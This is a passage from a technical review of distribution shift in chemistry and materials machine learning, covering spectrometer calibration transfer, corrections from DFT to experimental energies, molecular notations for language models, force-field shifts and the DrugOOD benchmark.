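| corn moisture (mp5) | 0.045 | 1.565 | 0.110 | 0.333 | 0.261 | 0.125 |
| corn protein (mp5) | 0.228 | 0.370 | 0.169 | 0.276 | 0.209 | 0.086 |
| corn starch (mp6) | 0.464 | 1.598 | 0.357 | 2.113 | 0.350 | 0.148 |
| tablets (A2) | 2.66 | 17.18 | 6.36 | 3.09 | 4.77 | 1.75 |

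Direct standardisation removed over 90% of the error for corn moisture, and the piecewise version was the best of the three classical corrections for tablets. But the piecewise version made the starch predictions worse than they were without correction. The corn figures are imprecise because each test used only 16 samples. For protein, the corrected error on the new instrument is lower than the error on the old one, which correcting the spectra should not normally achieve.

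The network's results are less impressive than they look. Fine-tuning used labelled spectra from the new instrument, 64 for corn, and a laboratory with that many could train a new calibration instead. Chen and colleagues also split the corn samples into training and test sets separately for each instrument. Their scores imply a different spread of moisture labels in the network's final test, so some of the test samples had probably been in its training set on the old instrument, with the same labels.

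### Networks without data from the new instrument

Even before fine-tuning, the same network was much less sensitive than PLS to the change of instrument. Its RMSE was 2.02 on both instruments for tablets, but rose from 0.047 to 0.251 for corn moisture.

Other networks did much worse on the tablets. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical-Chemistry-Informed Transformer for Infrared Spectra Modeling*, trained several networks on spectra of only 155 tablets from one instrument and tested them on spectra from the other. Four earlier designs had RMSEs between 8.8 and 17.9, depending on the network and which instrument supplied the training data.

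The paper's own network was more accurate. It estimates the smooth baseline under each spectrum and subtracts it, which removes much of what varies between instruments. The network adds the baseline back later because it may also contain chemical information. The RMSE was 6.9 on one instrument and 6.2 on the other, compared with 4.4 and 4.6 when the same design was trained and tested on the same instrument. The figure of 6.9 had a standard deviation of 3.3 over five runs, so a single trained network could be much better or worse.

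The loss from changing instruments also depends heavily on how the calibration was built, so a single figure for it would be misleading, even for one pair of spectrometers. For PLS on tablet spectra from the second instrument, the three papers report RMSEs of 4.5, 9.0 and 17.2 without correction. They divided the tablets differently, and Chen and colleagues also removed outliers and some of the wavelengths.

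### When the new instrument records less

Some of the loss may be impossible to correct. When Zhao and colleagues trained a new PLS calibration for corn moisture on the second instrument, its RMSE was 0.209, about twenty times the 0.010 on the first. This calibration involved no shift between instruments, so the second instrument's spectra probably contain less usable information about moisture. However, direct standardisation reached an RMSE of 0.110 in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so 0.209 is not a firm lower limit.

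Handheld instruments make this problem more obvious. Serva and colleagues transferred calibrations for butter from a laboratory spectrometer to three handheld ones. The laboratory instrument covers 1,100 to 2,500 nanometres, but the range shared by all four instruments ends at 1,600, so the transferred models could not use longer wavelengths.

Serva and colleagues scanned 20 butter samples on every instrument, used those scans to convert 50 laboratory spectra into handheld form, and added 10 labelled spectra from the handheld device. Two of the three devices worked fairly well for moisture, fat and the main groups of fatty acids. The third was less accurate and more variable. The best correction depended on the device and the property being measured, so the team recommends validating each device separately.

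### Computed labels and measured ones

Switching from computed to measured values can change the labels without changing the inputs. For example, a crystal structure is the same list of elements and positions whether its label comes from a DFT calculation or a laboratory measurement.

*Correcting DFT formation energies towards experimental accuracy using foundational MLIPs* (Reents, Bercx and Pizzi, 2026) compared computed and measured formation energies for 1,384 crystals. Energies computed with PBEsol, a common form of DFT, differed from measured ones by 0.178 eV per atom on average. ALIGNN's RMSE of 0.052 eV per atom on a random split of the Materials Project measures only its error relative to DFT, so its error relative to measured values could be several times as large.

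Much of the difference is systematic, since the computed energies were about 0.13 eV per atom too high on average. One known cause is that these forms of DFT make the oxygen molecule too stable. Formation energies are relative to the pure elements, so an error in the value for pure oxygen affects every oxide. The effect depends on how much oxygen the compound contains, so a single constant cannot correct all compounds. If the value for pure oxygen is 0.4 eV per atom too low, the formation energy is 0.2 eV per atom too high for a compound that is half oxygen, but only 0.08 eV per atom too high for one that is one-fifth oxygen.

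Energies based on r²SCAN, a more accurate form of DFT, remove about half of the gap. Reents and colleagues kept the same crystal structures but took their energies from a machine-learning model trained on r²SCAN calculations. The average error fell to 0.085 eV per atom, and its systematic part disappeared. This required no measured labels and no new DFT calculations.

DFT error accounts for only part of the remaining 0.085 eV per atom. The measurements are uncertain by about 0.025 eV per atom, and values from different collections can disagree by more than 0.07. The calculations also apply at absolute zero and the measurements at standard conditions, which typically adds a few hundredths of an electronvolt per atom to the difference between them even when both are correct.

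### What a thousand measurements recover

Reents and colleagues then trained simple regressors to predict the difference between the measured and computed energy of each crystal, an approach called delta-learning. Adding the predicted difference to the computed energy gives the corrected value. They trained on 80% of the crystals, about 1,100, and repeated the experiment with 30 random splits of the data.

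| Starting energies | Error before correction (eV per atom) | Error after correction (eV per atom) |
|---|---|---|
| PBEsol | 0.178 | 0.052 |
| r²SCAN-level model | 0.085 | 0.049 |

About 1,100 measurements therefore closed roughly 70% of the gap for the less compute-intensive method. Both methods ended near 0.05, which suggests that noise in the measured labels accounts for much of the remaining error. *Calibrating DFT formation enthalpy calculations by multi-fidelity machine learning* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) had earlier used a random forest in a similar way. According to Reents and colleagues, it lowered the error on 229 test materials from 0.096 to 0.062 eV per atom, starting from energies that already included simpler corrections.

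In the comparison with older methods, the correction made the energy less accurate for 23% of the test compounds, by an average of 0.037 eV per atom. An older method that adjusts the reference energies of some elements did so for a similar share, 22%, but by an average of 0.107 eV per atom.

Even small corrections can change which crystals count as stable, because stability depends on energy differences between competing compounds. DFT errors are often similar for similar compounds and cancel in the comparison, but separately predicted corrections may not. With the least restricted regressors and the strictest definition of stability, the corrections changed whether a crystal counted as stable in more than 15% of cases. Restricting the regressors more strongly reduced this to below 10%, or even 5%. Randomly shuffling the corrections among the crystals changed up to 45%, so the learned corrections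 preserve much of the cancellation.

All these tests split the data at random, so most test crystals probably resembled crystals in the training set. The correction is a learned model too, and compounds of an element missing from the measured set would be a category shift for it. The experiment doesn't show how accurate it would be on those compounds.

### Pretraining on simulated polymers

Delta-learning needs a computed value for every new material. Pretraining a network on many computed labels and then fine-tuning it on a few measured ones avoids this. *Omics-scale polymer computational database transferable to real-world artificial intelligence applications* (2025) describes PolyOmics, a polymer database designed for this approach. For 13 properties with both simulated and measured values, pretraining consistently gave better results than training on the measurements alone.

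A larger simulated database can further reduce the error on measured values. *Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational Materials Databases* (2024) found this effect for polymers and inorganic materials, and PolyOmics tested how common it is. The error is expected to follow a power law, proportional to n^(−α), where n is the number of simulated examples. With α = 0.2, ten times as much simulated data would lower the error by 37%.

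The PolyOmics team paired each of 43 pretraining tasks with each of 61 measured properties and found notable scaling in 635 of the 2,623 pairs, about 24%. The low share is not surprising, since many of the pairs join unrelated properties, but it does mean that simulated data help mainly when the simulated property is related to the measured one. Even then, some measured labels are necessary, because a simulation's errors can't be found from simulated data alone.

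*Transfer learning from first-principles calculations to experiments with chemistry-informed domain transformation* (2025) points out that most transfer learning methods assume that the two data sets share either their input features or their target property. Combining data sets that differ in both is harder.

### One molecule in several notations

A language model usually receives a molecule as text, and the same molecule can be written in many ways. SMILES, the most common notation, lists atoms in the order of a walk through the structure. Acetic acid is CC(=O)O if the walk starts at one end and OC(=O)C if it starts at the other. It can also be written as its systematic name, ethanoic acid. Software can convert all SMILES strings for a molecule to one "canonical" string, although different programs may choose different strings.

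In *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) gave GPT-5 the same 2,919 molecules in three notations. Each molecule had exactly two halogen atoms, and the model had to count the bonds on the shortest path between them. It used little reasoning and no software tools.

| Notation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| MolJSON (explicit lists of atoms and bonds) | 98.5% |
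| SMILES | 92.2% |
| systematic name | 82.7% |

When molecules were given by chemical name, 17.3% of answers were wrong, compared with 1.5% for MolJSON. Molecules with fused rings accounted for most of the difference. The correct answer to each question depends only on the molecule, so the notation must have caused the extra errors.

GPT-5 did best with MolJSON, even though Runcie and colleagues had only just invented it and the model had no training in it. SMILES strings and chemical names are common in chemical databases and papers, but GPT-5 has to reconstruct the structure from them first. MolJSON worked better because it states every bond directly. Familiarity therefore doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy, since an unfamiliar notation can improve accuracy if it makes the task easier.

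Reading a notation and writing it are also different skills. GPT-5 correctly converted SMILES to MolJSON for 92.3% of molecules, but SMILES to names for only 43.5%. It evidently read most of the SMILES strings correctly and made most of its naming errors when writing the names.

No molecular notation is best for every task. Raja, Morris and Chai (2026) tested 16 language models with nine notations on eight tasks. The models did best on questions about structure with notations that list atoms and bonds explicitly, but all 16 did best with systematic names when finding the molecule that matches a description.

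### Rewriting a string without changing the notation

A cleaner test of form shift keeps the notation and changes only the order of the atoms. Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) argue in *MolecularIQ* that a model that reasons about structure should give the same answer for any valid SMILES string of the same molecule, and that a drop in accuracy on rewritten strings suggests it relies on memorised canonical patterns. They cite *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025), which reports that accuracy dropped significantly on several tasks when randomly ordered strings replaced canonical ones.

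Training on several strings for each molecule makes a model's predictions depend less on which string it is given. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) compared a chemical model's predictions across different strings for the same hydrocarbon-based molecules. After ordinary fine-tuning, the predictions varied from string to string. Adding randomly ordered strings to the training data made the predictions more consistent without reducing performance.

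However, consistent answers can still be wrong. Yan, Chen and Cho (2025), in *Inconsistency of LLMs in Molecular Representations*, found that general-purpose language models gave the same prediction from a molecule's SMILES string as from its name at most 1% of the time. Additional training raised agreement but not accuracy.

Such low agreement is partly a sign of low accuracy. Suppose each question has one right answer, and a model is right 80% of the time with each notation. It must then be right with both at least 60% of the time, so its answers agree at least that often. If they agree only 1% of the time, the two accuracies add up to at most 101%, so at least one is about 50% or lower. Training the model to give matching answers can make it give the same wrong answer in both notations.

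### Changed inputs and changed labels

A new notation or instrument changes the input for the same label. Replacing a computed value with a measured one changes the label for the same input. This determines what a repair requires:

| Change | Same substance, same label? | What a repair needs |
|---|---|---|
| another SMILES string | yes | software that converts the string |
| another spectrometer | yes | samples scanned on both instruments, without labels |
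| measured instead of computed value | no | measured labels, or a more accurate calculation |

Aligning the inputs cannot correct a difference between computed and measured labels, because the inputs may already be identical. A classifier given the same 1,384 crystal structures from the computed and measured sets could not tell the sets apart, and MROT could match every structure to itself at a distance of zero. Neither method would detect that the labels differ by 0.178 eV per atom on average. This is a concept shift, which is why the transfer from simulated to experimental metal-organic frameworks used some experimental labels.

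A change of instrument can look like a concept shift too. Suppose the old instrument reads 0.5 at some wavelength for a corn sample with 10% moisture and 0.6 for one with 11%, while the new instrument reads 0.6 for the sample with 10%. A reading of 0.6 then means 11% in training and 10% in use, so P(Y|X) has changed if X is the raw reading. But subtracting 0.1 from every new reading restores the old relation, and scanning the same samples on both instruments is enough to find this correction. A SMILES string is not ambiguous in this way, because it describes the same molecule wherever it appears.

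If a laboratory replaces its spectrometer and its reference method for moisture at the same time, it can separate the effects of the two changes by keeping some old samples. Scanning them on both spectrometers shows how much the new instrument changes the predictions. Analysing them with both reference methods shows how much the labels have changed, which correcting the spectra would not reveal.

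## Force fields for atoms: three shifts at once

A force field predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Machine-learned force fields, also called machine-learned interatomic potentials, learn both from DFT calculations and then predict them much faster. Many compute the force on atom i from how the energy E changes with the atom's position r_i:

$$F_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial r_i}$$

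Force fields are mainly used in molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of atoms. At each time step, the force field predicts the forces on the atoms, and the program uses them to update the atoms' positions. With time steps of 0.5 femtoseconds, a simulation of 100 picoseconds takes 200,000 steps. Each prediction helps determine the next input, so an error can lead the simulation to arrangements unlike any in the training data, where further errors are more likely.

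Chemists use force fields to avoid running DFT calculations, so they apply them to unseen systems, for which they don't already have the DFT forces.

### Features, labels and connectivity

Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025), in *Understanding and mitigating distribution shifts for universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, distinguish three shifts:

- **Atomic features:** the new system has different elements, different proportions of them, or a different number of atoms.
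- **Force size:** the forces, which are the labels, are stronger or weaker than usual. Squeezing the two atoms of a hydrogen molecule together, for example, produces a very strong force.
- **Connectivity:** the atoms have a different pattern of neighbours. A graph network links every pair of atoms closer together than a fixed cutoff, so a compact cage of atoms gives a different graph from a flat molecule.

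Changes in atomic features and connectivity are category shifts. A change in force size is a label-range shift if the new forces lie outside the training range. These shifts can occur separately. For example, heating a familiar molecule makes strong forces more common without changing its elements. A new molecule may differ from the training data in all three ways.

Kreiman and Krishnapriyan count a structure as out-of-distribution if its force size, number of atoms or connectivity is more than one standard deviation from the training mean. This rule is loose. If the three measures were independent and normally distributed, 32% of the training structures would exceed this threshold on each measure, and 68% would exceed it on at least one. Many of the structures counted as out-of-distribution may therefore lie well within the training range.

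By this rule, large models had force errors 2 to 10 times higher on out-of-distribution structures. The preprint, *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*, reports this for four models. The journal version reports it for seven, most of them trained on more than 100 million structures. MACE-OFF, a model for organic molecules trained on 951,000 structures, was tested on 10,000 new molecules and was about ten times less accurate on those that were out-of-distribution.

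One test in the preprint ran the model MACE-MP on its own training set, and the error still rose as force size moved away from the typical value. Part of the pattern may therefore come from rare or strong forces being harder to fit, even without a shift. The journal version uses separate validation data for models of this kind.

Strong forces also tend to produce large absolute errors. A 5% error is 0.05 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å) for a force of 1 eV/Å and 0.5 eV/Å for a force of 10 eV/Å. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) However, this scaling cannot explain why MACE-OFF's error also rose for unusually weak forces.

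### Checking for a shift without labels

A new element is easy to spot from the chemical formula, but unusual forces are harder because the true forces are unknown until someone runs DFT. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan suggest estimating them with a physical approximation that takes little compute. For aspirin, they compared DFT with sGDML, a simple model that has to be fitted separately to each molecule. sGDML's absolute errors were large, but the sizes of its predicted forces correlated strongly with the DFT values, so it could still identify the arrangements of atoms with unusually strong forces.

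Suppose the DFT forces in the training set reach 2 eV/Å and the approximation always gives 70% of the DFT value. If the approximation gives 2.1 eV/Å for a new structure, the DFT force is 3 eV/Å. Comparing 2.1 with the DFT maximum of 2 would make the structure look barely unusual. Running the approximation on the training set too gives a maximum of 1.4, and 2.1 is 50% above that, just as 3 is 50% above 2.

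The check works only if the approximation ranks forces well, and the only published evidence that it does is one example, aspirin. In a test on catalysts, energies from another fast method correlated only very weakly with DFT. A user can measure the correlation on the training set first, although it may not hold for a different kind of molecule.

To compare connectivity, Kreiman and Krishnapriyan use the normalised graph Laplacian, a matrix computed from the links between atoms:

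$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, A has a 1 for each linked pair of atoms and 0 elsewhere, and D lists each atom's number of neighbours on its diagonal. For three atoms, a triangle links every pair, while a chain links only the middle atom to the other two:

$$L_{triangle} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L_{chain} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} & 0 \\ -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} & 1 & -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} \\ 0 & -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

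An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which Lv = λv for some non-zero list of numbers v. For the triangle, v = (1, −1, 0) gives Lv = (1.5, −1.5, 0), so 1.5 is an eigenvalue. For the chain, v = (1, 0, −1) gives Lv = v, so 1 is an eigenvalue. The three eigenvalues are (0, 1.5, 1.5) for the triangle and (0, 1, 2) for the chain. The squared spectral distance between the graphs is the sum of the squared differences between these eigenvalues, 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

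The links depend on the cutoff and need not be chemical bonds. In a water molecule, each hydrogen atom is about 0.96 Å from the oxygen atom and 1.5 Å from the other hydrogen. A cutoff of 1.2 Å therefore gives a chain, and a cutoff of 2 Å gives a triangle.

For a new molecule, the measure is the distance from its eigenvalues to the average eigenvalues of the training graphs. Molecules with fewer atoms have fewer eigenvalues, so the method fills the missing places with zeros, which makes the distance depend on size too. For example, a 10-atom molecule and a 20-atom molecule have a squared distance of about 11 if every pair of atoms in each is linked. When Kreiman and Krishnapriyan tested the effect of connectivity, they left out molecules with unusual atomic features, which should reduce the effect of size.

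Unlike a classifier that only separates old data from new, these checks show which property has changed.

### Changing the neighbour cutoff

Because the cutoff determines the graph, changing it can make an unfamiliar graph more like those in training. For each new molecule, Kreiman and Krishnapriyan tried several cutoffs and kept the one whose graph had the smallest spectral distance to the training average. The search takes less than a minute per molecule and needs no labels.

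The average benefit was small. On the 10,000 new molecules, MACE-OFF's force error fell from 26.75 to 26.0 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström (meV/Å), or about 3%. A few molecules improved much more, including one whose error fell from 875 to 374 meV/Å.

Kreiman and Krishnapriyan say that the method virtually never makes predictions worse, since the user can always return to the original cutoff. But a user without labels would not know when to do so, because the method selects a cutoff by graph similarity, not by error.

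### Training at test time

The second remedy, test-time training, briefly adjusts the network for each new molecule:

1. Train the network's shared layers and one output layer to predict the energies and forces from a cheap approximation.
2. Freeze the shared layers and train a second output layer on the DFT labels.
3. For a new molecule, compute the cheap labels and adjust the shared layers for a short time to fit them, keeping both output layers fixed.
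4. Predict the DFT energies and forces with the second output layer.

Step 2 makes the DFT predictions depend on features also used to predict the low-compute labels, so improving those features in step 3 can improve the DFT predictions too. Multi-task fine-tuning on force data also trains two output layers, but it ends before the new molecules are available. Too much training in step 3 is harmful, so Kreiman and Krishnapriyan stopped early if the error on the low-compute labels fell to its usual level for familiar molecules.

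The table gives force errors in meV/Å. GFN2-xTB is a simplified quantum calculation.

| Test data | Cheap approximation | Error on familiar data | Error on new data | After test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 new molecules | sGDML | 12.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 |
| the same molecules | GFN2-xTB | – | 78.3 | 56.6 |
| a small peptide, strong forces | sGDML | 11.6 | 36.8 | 26.5 |
| stachyose (a sugar), strong forces | sGDML | 11.7 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
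| "buckyball catcher", strong forces | sGDML | 8.7 | 16.4 | 12.7 |

In the first row, the method removed 30% of the gap between new and familiar molecules. This required DFT labels for about 20 structures of each new molecule to train sGDML. GFN2-xTB needs no DFT labels, but the error in that row was still 56.6 after test-time training, more than twice MACE-OFF's error without any remedy.

A few labels may still be more useful for test-time training than for ordinary fine-tuning. With 15 labelled structures of naphthalene, test-time training gave better results than direct fine-tuning, which severely overfit.

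The last three rows are the clearest test of a shift in force size, because the molecule stays the same. The training structures had an average force per atom below 1.7 eV/Å and the test structures an average above it. The errors were 1.9 to 3.2 times as high on the strong forces, and test-time training removed 41% to 48% of the increase. This reduction may overstate what the method can do without labels, because the sGDML models for the peptide and the sugar came from earlier work and their training data probably included strong forces.

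A change in temperature can cause the same shift. When a network trained on aspirin at 500 kelvin simulated the molecule at that temperature, its simulations stayed stable for 72 picoseconds. At 700 kelvin, where strong forces are more common, they stayed stable for only 6.5 picoseconds. Test-time training extended this to 53 picoseconds.

The same network had learned from only three molecules: aspirin, benzene and uracil. Test-time training cut its force errors on naphthalene and toluene from about 200 to below 25 meV/Å and made the simulations stable. However, the sGDML models alone also gave stable simulations. The naphthalene model had an error of 42 meV/Å with 50 labelled structures and 21 with 100, so a few dozen more labels would have made this simple model about as accurate as the network after test-time training.

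Kreiman and Krishnapriyan conclude that current networks can model more diverse chemistry but are inadequately trained. The results only partly support this, because test-time training also adds information about each new molecule. The improvement therefore does not show that better training beforehand would have been enough.

### Forces that are systematically too weak

Test-time training has been proven to help only for a simplified linear model and certain inputs. The proof relies on inputs where atoms are so close together that the model underpredicts both the DFT energy and the energy from a method that takes less compute than DFT. Correcting the error in the lower-compute energy then also reduces the error in the DFT energy.

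Underprediction is common in practice too. In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested three "universal" force fields, which cover most of the periodic table. They simulated 1,000 unfamiliar crystals at 1,000 kelvin, took ten high-energy structures from each, and fitted a line to each crystal's predicted forces plotted against its DFT forces. For each model, the slope was below 1 for more than 90% of the crystals, so the predicted forces were generally too weak.

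Deng and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Most of the structures came from calculations that move atoms towards their lowest-energy positions, where forces are small, so simulations at high temperature involve larger forces than most of the training data. The average force in any direction is zero, so predicted forces that shrink towards zero also move towards the best constant prediction. This may be a case of the fallback that Kang and colleagues described.

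A slope below 1 does not prove that a model is biased. When information is incomplete, as with the dipole moments in BOOM, even the best possible predictions have a slope below 1, and multiplying them by a number above 1 would increase the squared error.

Deng and colleagues' correction provides better evidence. They multiplied all of one model's predictions for a lithium compound by a single number, which they fitted to one high-energy structure. The slope rose from 0.859 to 0.965 and the average error on other structures fell from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å, so the underprediction was real but made up a fairly small part of the error. Fine-tuning the whole model on ten structures lowered the error to 0.125 eV/Å.

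This correction needs a DFT calculation on the new material and can change only the strength of the predicted forces. Test-time training can also change their direction, but it depends on the quality of the fast approximation.

More varied training data reduces the underprediction. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (2024) reports less of it in models trained only on OMat24, a large data set that includes structures far from their lowest energy. Fine-tuning those models on the older kind of data seems to bring back some of the underprediction.

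### Universal force fields in 2025 and 2026

Newer models still lose accuracy on unusual forces. Of the seven models in Kreiman and Krishnapriyan's journal version, the three trained on OMat24 all had larger errors when force sizes were far from typical. Another model did worse on molecules with high charge or spin, although its test data contained very few highly charged molecules.

Whether strong forces reduce accuracy depends on how one measures the error. In *Understanding compression-extension error asymmetry in universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Du, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 3,249 crystals from two collections, which they compressed and stretched. At a 10% change in length, every model had a larger median force error under compression than under stretching. Across all the models, the error under compression was 2.1 times as large in one collection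 and 3.3 times as large in the other.

But compression also produces much stronger forces. In the first collection, forces became about 12 times as strong when compression increased from 1% to 10%, and the error grew by a smaller factor, so the relative error (the error divided by the average force) fell. The relative error also fell under compression in the second collection and under stretching in both collections.

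Du and colleagues then compared compressed and stretched versions of the same crystal with forces of similar size. Errors on the compressed versions were 0.99 to 1.20 times those on the stretched versions in the first collection, depending on the model, and 1.11 to 1.47 times in the second. Force size therefore explains much of the difference, but the models were still somewhat less accurate on compressed crystals in the second collection.

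Unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts are also difficult. Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, trained models on small sets of molecules and tested them on related ones. Most models did well on longer carbon chains. But after training on alcohols and aldehydes, even the most accurate model trained from scratch had force errors more than ten times as high on carboxylic acids, whose characteristic group combines parts of the alcohol and aldehyde groups. Fine-tuned universal models were not consistently better than models trained from scratch.

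Most of the error on the acids was in the strength of the forces, not their direction. The error was concentrated on the acid group, while predictions for the rest of the molecule were good. Multiplying every force by the same number, as Deng and colleagues did, would therefore not fix it.

For a universal model, a large ratio between the two errors can be misleading, because fine-tuning can raise the ratio without making the model worse on new molecules. Before fine-tuning, a version of MACE had similar errors on an alcohol and an acid. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the error on the alcohol but left the error on the acid largely unchanged. If both errors start at 100 and the error on the alcohol falls to 10, the ratio rises from 1 to 10. Nourollah and colleagues suggest that both molecules were familiar to the original model because its training data covered similar chemistry, so the acid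 was new only compared with the fine-tuning data.

A low average error does not guarantee a stable simulation either. *Challenging Atomistic Foundation Models on Disordered Carbons* (Hart, Brookes and colleagues, 2026) tested six universal models on carbon in many forms, then used four of them to simulate carbon melting, cooling and reorganising. All the simulations of pure carbon finished. The table shows the results for carbon with added oxygen and hydrogen, and the force errors as a percentage of typical force size.

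| Model | Error on graphene oxide | Error on isolated carbon clusters | Simulations completed, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MH-1 | 13% | 19% | 35 |
| ORB-v3 | 14% | 18% | 33 |
| MACE-MP-0b3 | 33% | 32% | 25 |
| MACE-OMAT-0 | 26% | 25% | 18 |
| MatterSim | 27% | 22% | not run |
| UMA | 10% | 401% | not run |

UMA had the lowest error on graphene oxide, which contains oxygen and hydrogen. But it failed completely on isolated clusters, although its training data included molecules and clusters. Hart and colleagues suggest that the cause may be UMA's separate outputs for different kinds of system. They used the output for inorganic materials, and what the model had learned about clusters may not have transferred to that output.

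MACE-OMAT-0 was more accurate than MACE-MP-0b3 on both graphene oxide and clusters, yet it completed fewer simulations. A simulation passes through many atomic arrangements between those in the test sets, and a large error on one arrangement can make the simulation fail.

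## Drug candidates: new scaffolds, targets and assays

Models for drug discovery mostly learn from laboratory measurements. These labels are noisy and depend on the details of the experiment, whereas the DFT calculations that a force field learns from give the same label each time they are repeated. A drug usually works by binding to a particular protein, its target. An assay is an experiment that measures a molecule's effect on the target, often as the IC50, the concentration that halves the protein's activity. Chemists often convert this to a pIC50, the negative base-10 logarithm of the concentration in moles per litre. A pIC50 of 6 corresponds to 1 micromolar (µM), and a molecule with a pIC50 of 7 has the same effect at a tenth of that concentration.

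A new project can bring a new scaffold, target and assay at once. New scaffolds and targets are category shifts. A new assay can also change the label of a molecule already in the training data, which is a concept shift.

### How DrugOOD separates the changes

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *DrugOOD*, turned the ChEMBL database into a separate test for each kind of change. In the main task, the model receives a molecule and a protein's sequence of amino acids, and predicts whether the molecule is active against the protein. They built each test in four steps:

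1. Group the data points that share an assay, a scaffold, a number of atoms, a protein or a protein family.
2. Put the groups in order, by molecule size for scaffolds and atom counts, and by number of data points for the rest.
3. Cut the ordered list so that about 60% of the data points go to training, 20% to validation and 20% to the final test.
4. Set aside some random examples from the training groups as an ordinary test.

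The table shows the AUROC of an ordinarily trained network on the cleanest data, from the 2023 version of the paper.

| What is new in the test | Familiar groups | New groups | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| assay | 89.7 | 70.9 | 18.9 |
| scaffold | 84.2 | 68.7 | 15.5 |
| number of atoms | 92.8 | 66.4 | 26.4 |
| protein | 90.3 | 68.6 | 21.7 |
| protein family | 86.8 | 71.8 | 15.0 |

Part of the drop for new scaffolds comes from differences in molecule size, because the order in step 2 puts scaffolds from large and small molecules at opposite ends. The validation groups lie between the training and test groups in this order, and their AUROC was also in between, at 78.8 for scaffolds and 81.9 for atom counts. For assays and protein families, the validation groups were harder than the test groups, so the number of data points in a group is a poor measure of how unfamiliar it is.

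The drop for new proteins may also be larger than necessary, because Ji and colleagues represented the protein sequences with a standard version of BERT, a language model trained on English text. A model trained on proteins might lose less accuracy.

Some of these failures would not have shown up in accuracy alone. On the validation set of new protein families, accuracy was 92.3%, higher than the 87.9% on familiar families, although the AUROC was only 66.4. Most of the compounds in that set probably had the same label, so a model could classify most of them correctly without ranking them well.

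### Little gain from methods designed for shift

Ji and colleagues also tried five training methods designed for distribution shift. One was DANN, the feature-matching method that Wu and colleagues compared with MROT. Another, GroupDRO, gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors. For four of the five kinds of change, none of the methods beat ordinary training on new groups. For the fifth, new protein families, Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples, scored 73.1, while ordinary training scored 71.8. The ordinary result varied by about 1 point between runs, so this gain may be due to chance.

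Some of the methods did much worse. On new molecule sizes, invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that predict the label equally well in every group, had an AUROC of 56.6, compared with 66.4 for ordinary training. On familiar sizes it had 74.9, compared with 92.8, so it had failed to fit the training data. Ji and colleagues suggest that such methods need enough examples in each group. In the 2022 version, the cleanest data had 120,498 data points spread across 34,807 scaffolds, or about 3.5 per scaffold.

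More data of lower quality did not help much either. DrugOOD has three noise levels, the cleanest of which includes only assays with 50 to 3,000 molecules, a well-identified target and no values recorded merely as "more than" or "less than" some concentration. The noisiest has more than four times as much data. From the cleanest level to the noisiest, the AUROC fell from 90.3 to 78.9 on familiar proteins and stayed at about 68 on new ones, so the gap halved only because the model got worse on familiar proteins. (The published table is labelled as an assay shift, but its figures for the cleanest level match the protein test.) However, the test labels also became noisier, so the extra data may have helped the model without improving these scores.

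### How an assay changes a label

The same molecule can have different IC50 values in two assays on the same protein. Many assays on enzymes include a substrate, the molecule that the enzyme normally acts on. If a drug competes with the substrate for the same site, then

$$IC_{50} = K_i\left(1 + \frac{[S]}{K_m}\right)$$

Here K_i measures how tightly the drug binds (lower is tighter), [S] is the substrate concentration, and K_m is a constant for the enzyme and substrate. Suppose K_i is 1 µM. If one laboratory uses a substrate concentration equal to K_m, the IC50 is 2 µM, a pIC50 of 5.7. If another uses ten times as much substrate, the IC50 is 11 µM, a pIC50 of 4.96. DrugOOD uses a threshold of 5 when the median label is unusually high or low. With that threshold, the molecule is labelled active in the first laboratory and inactive in the second.

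If both laboratories report their substrate concentrations and K_m, anyone can convert the values to K_i and remove the difference. No such formula connects assays that measure different things. *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening* (Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester, 2025) reports that the drug vorinostat has a pIC50 of 7.4 against the enzyme HDAC6 and 5.8 against HCT-116, a line of cancer cells, so halving the cells' growth takes about 40 times the concentration that halves the enzyme's activity.

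In DrugOOD, Ji and colleagues average all the values for the same molecule and protein. Each pair therefore has a single label across assays, and the assay test does not measure this relabelling directly. The test can still include differences between assays, because different molecules get their labels from different experiments. In a second task, the model receives only the molecule, and the label is an average over all its values, even for different targets. Averaging the two vorinostat values would give 6.6, far from both measurements.

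### Fingerprint similarity

To say how unfamiliar a molecule is, chemists usually compare fingerprints. A Morgan fingerprint lists the patterns found around each atom, typically up to two bonds away. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules A and B is the number of patterns they share divided by the number of patterns that occur in at least one of them:

$$S(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

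The distance is 1 − S. As a simplified example, take only each atom and its direct neighbours, and treat hydrogens as part of the atom they are attached to:

| Molecule | Patterns |
|---|---|
| methanol | CH₃ next to O; OH next to C |
| ethanol | CH₃ next to C; CH₂ between C and O; OH next to C |
| propanol | CH₃ next to C; CH₂ between C and C; CH₂ between C and O; OH next to C |

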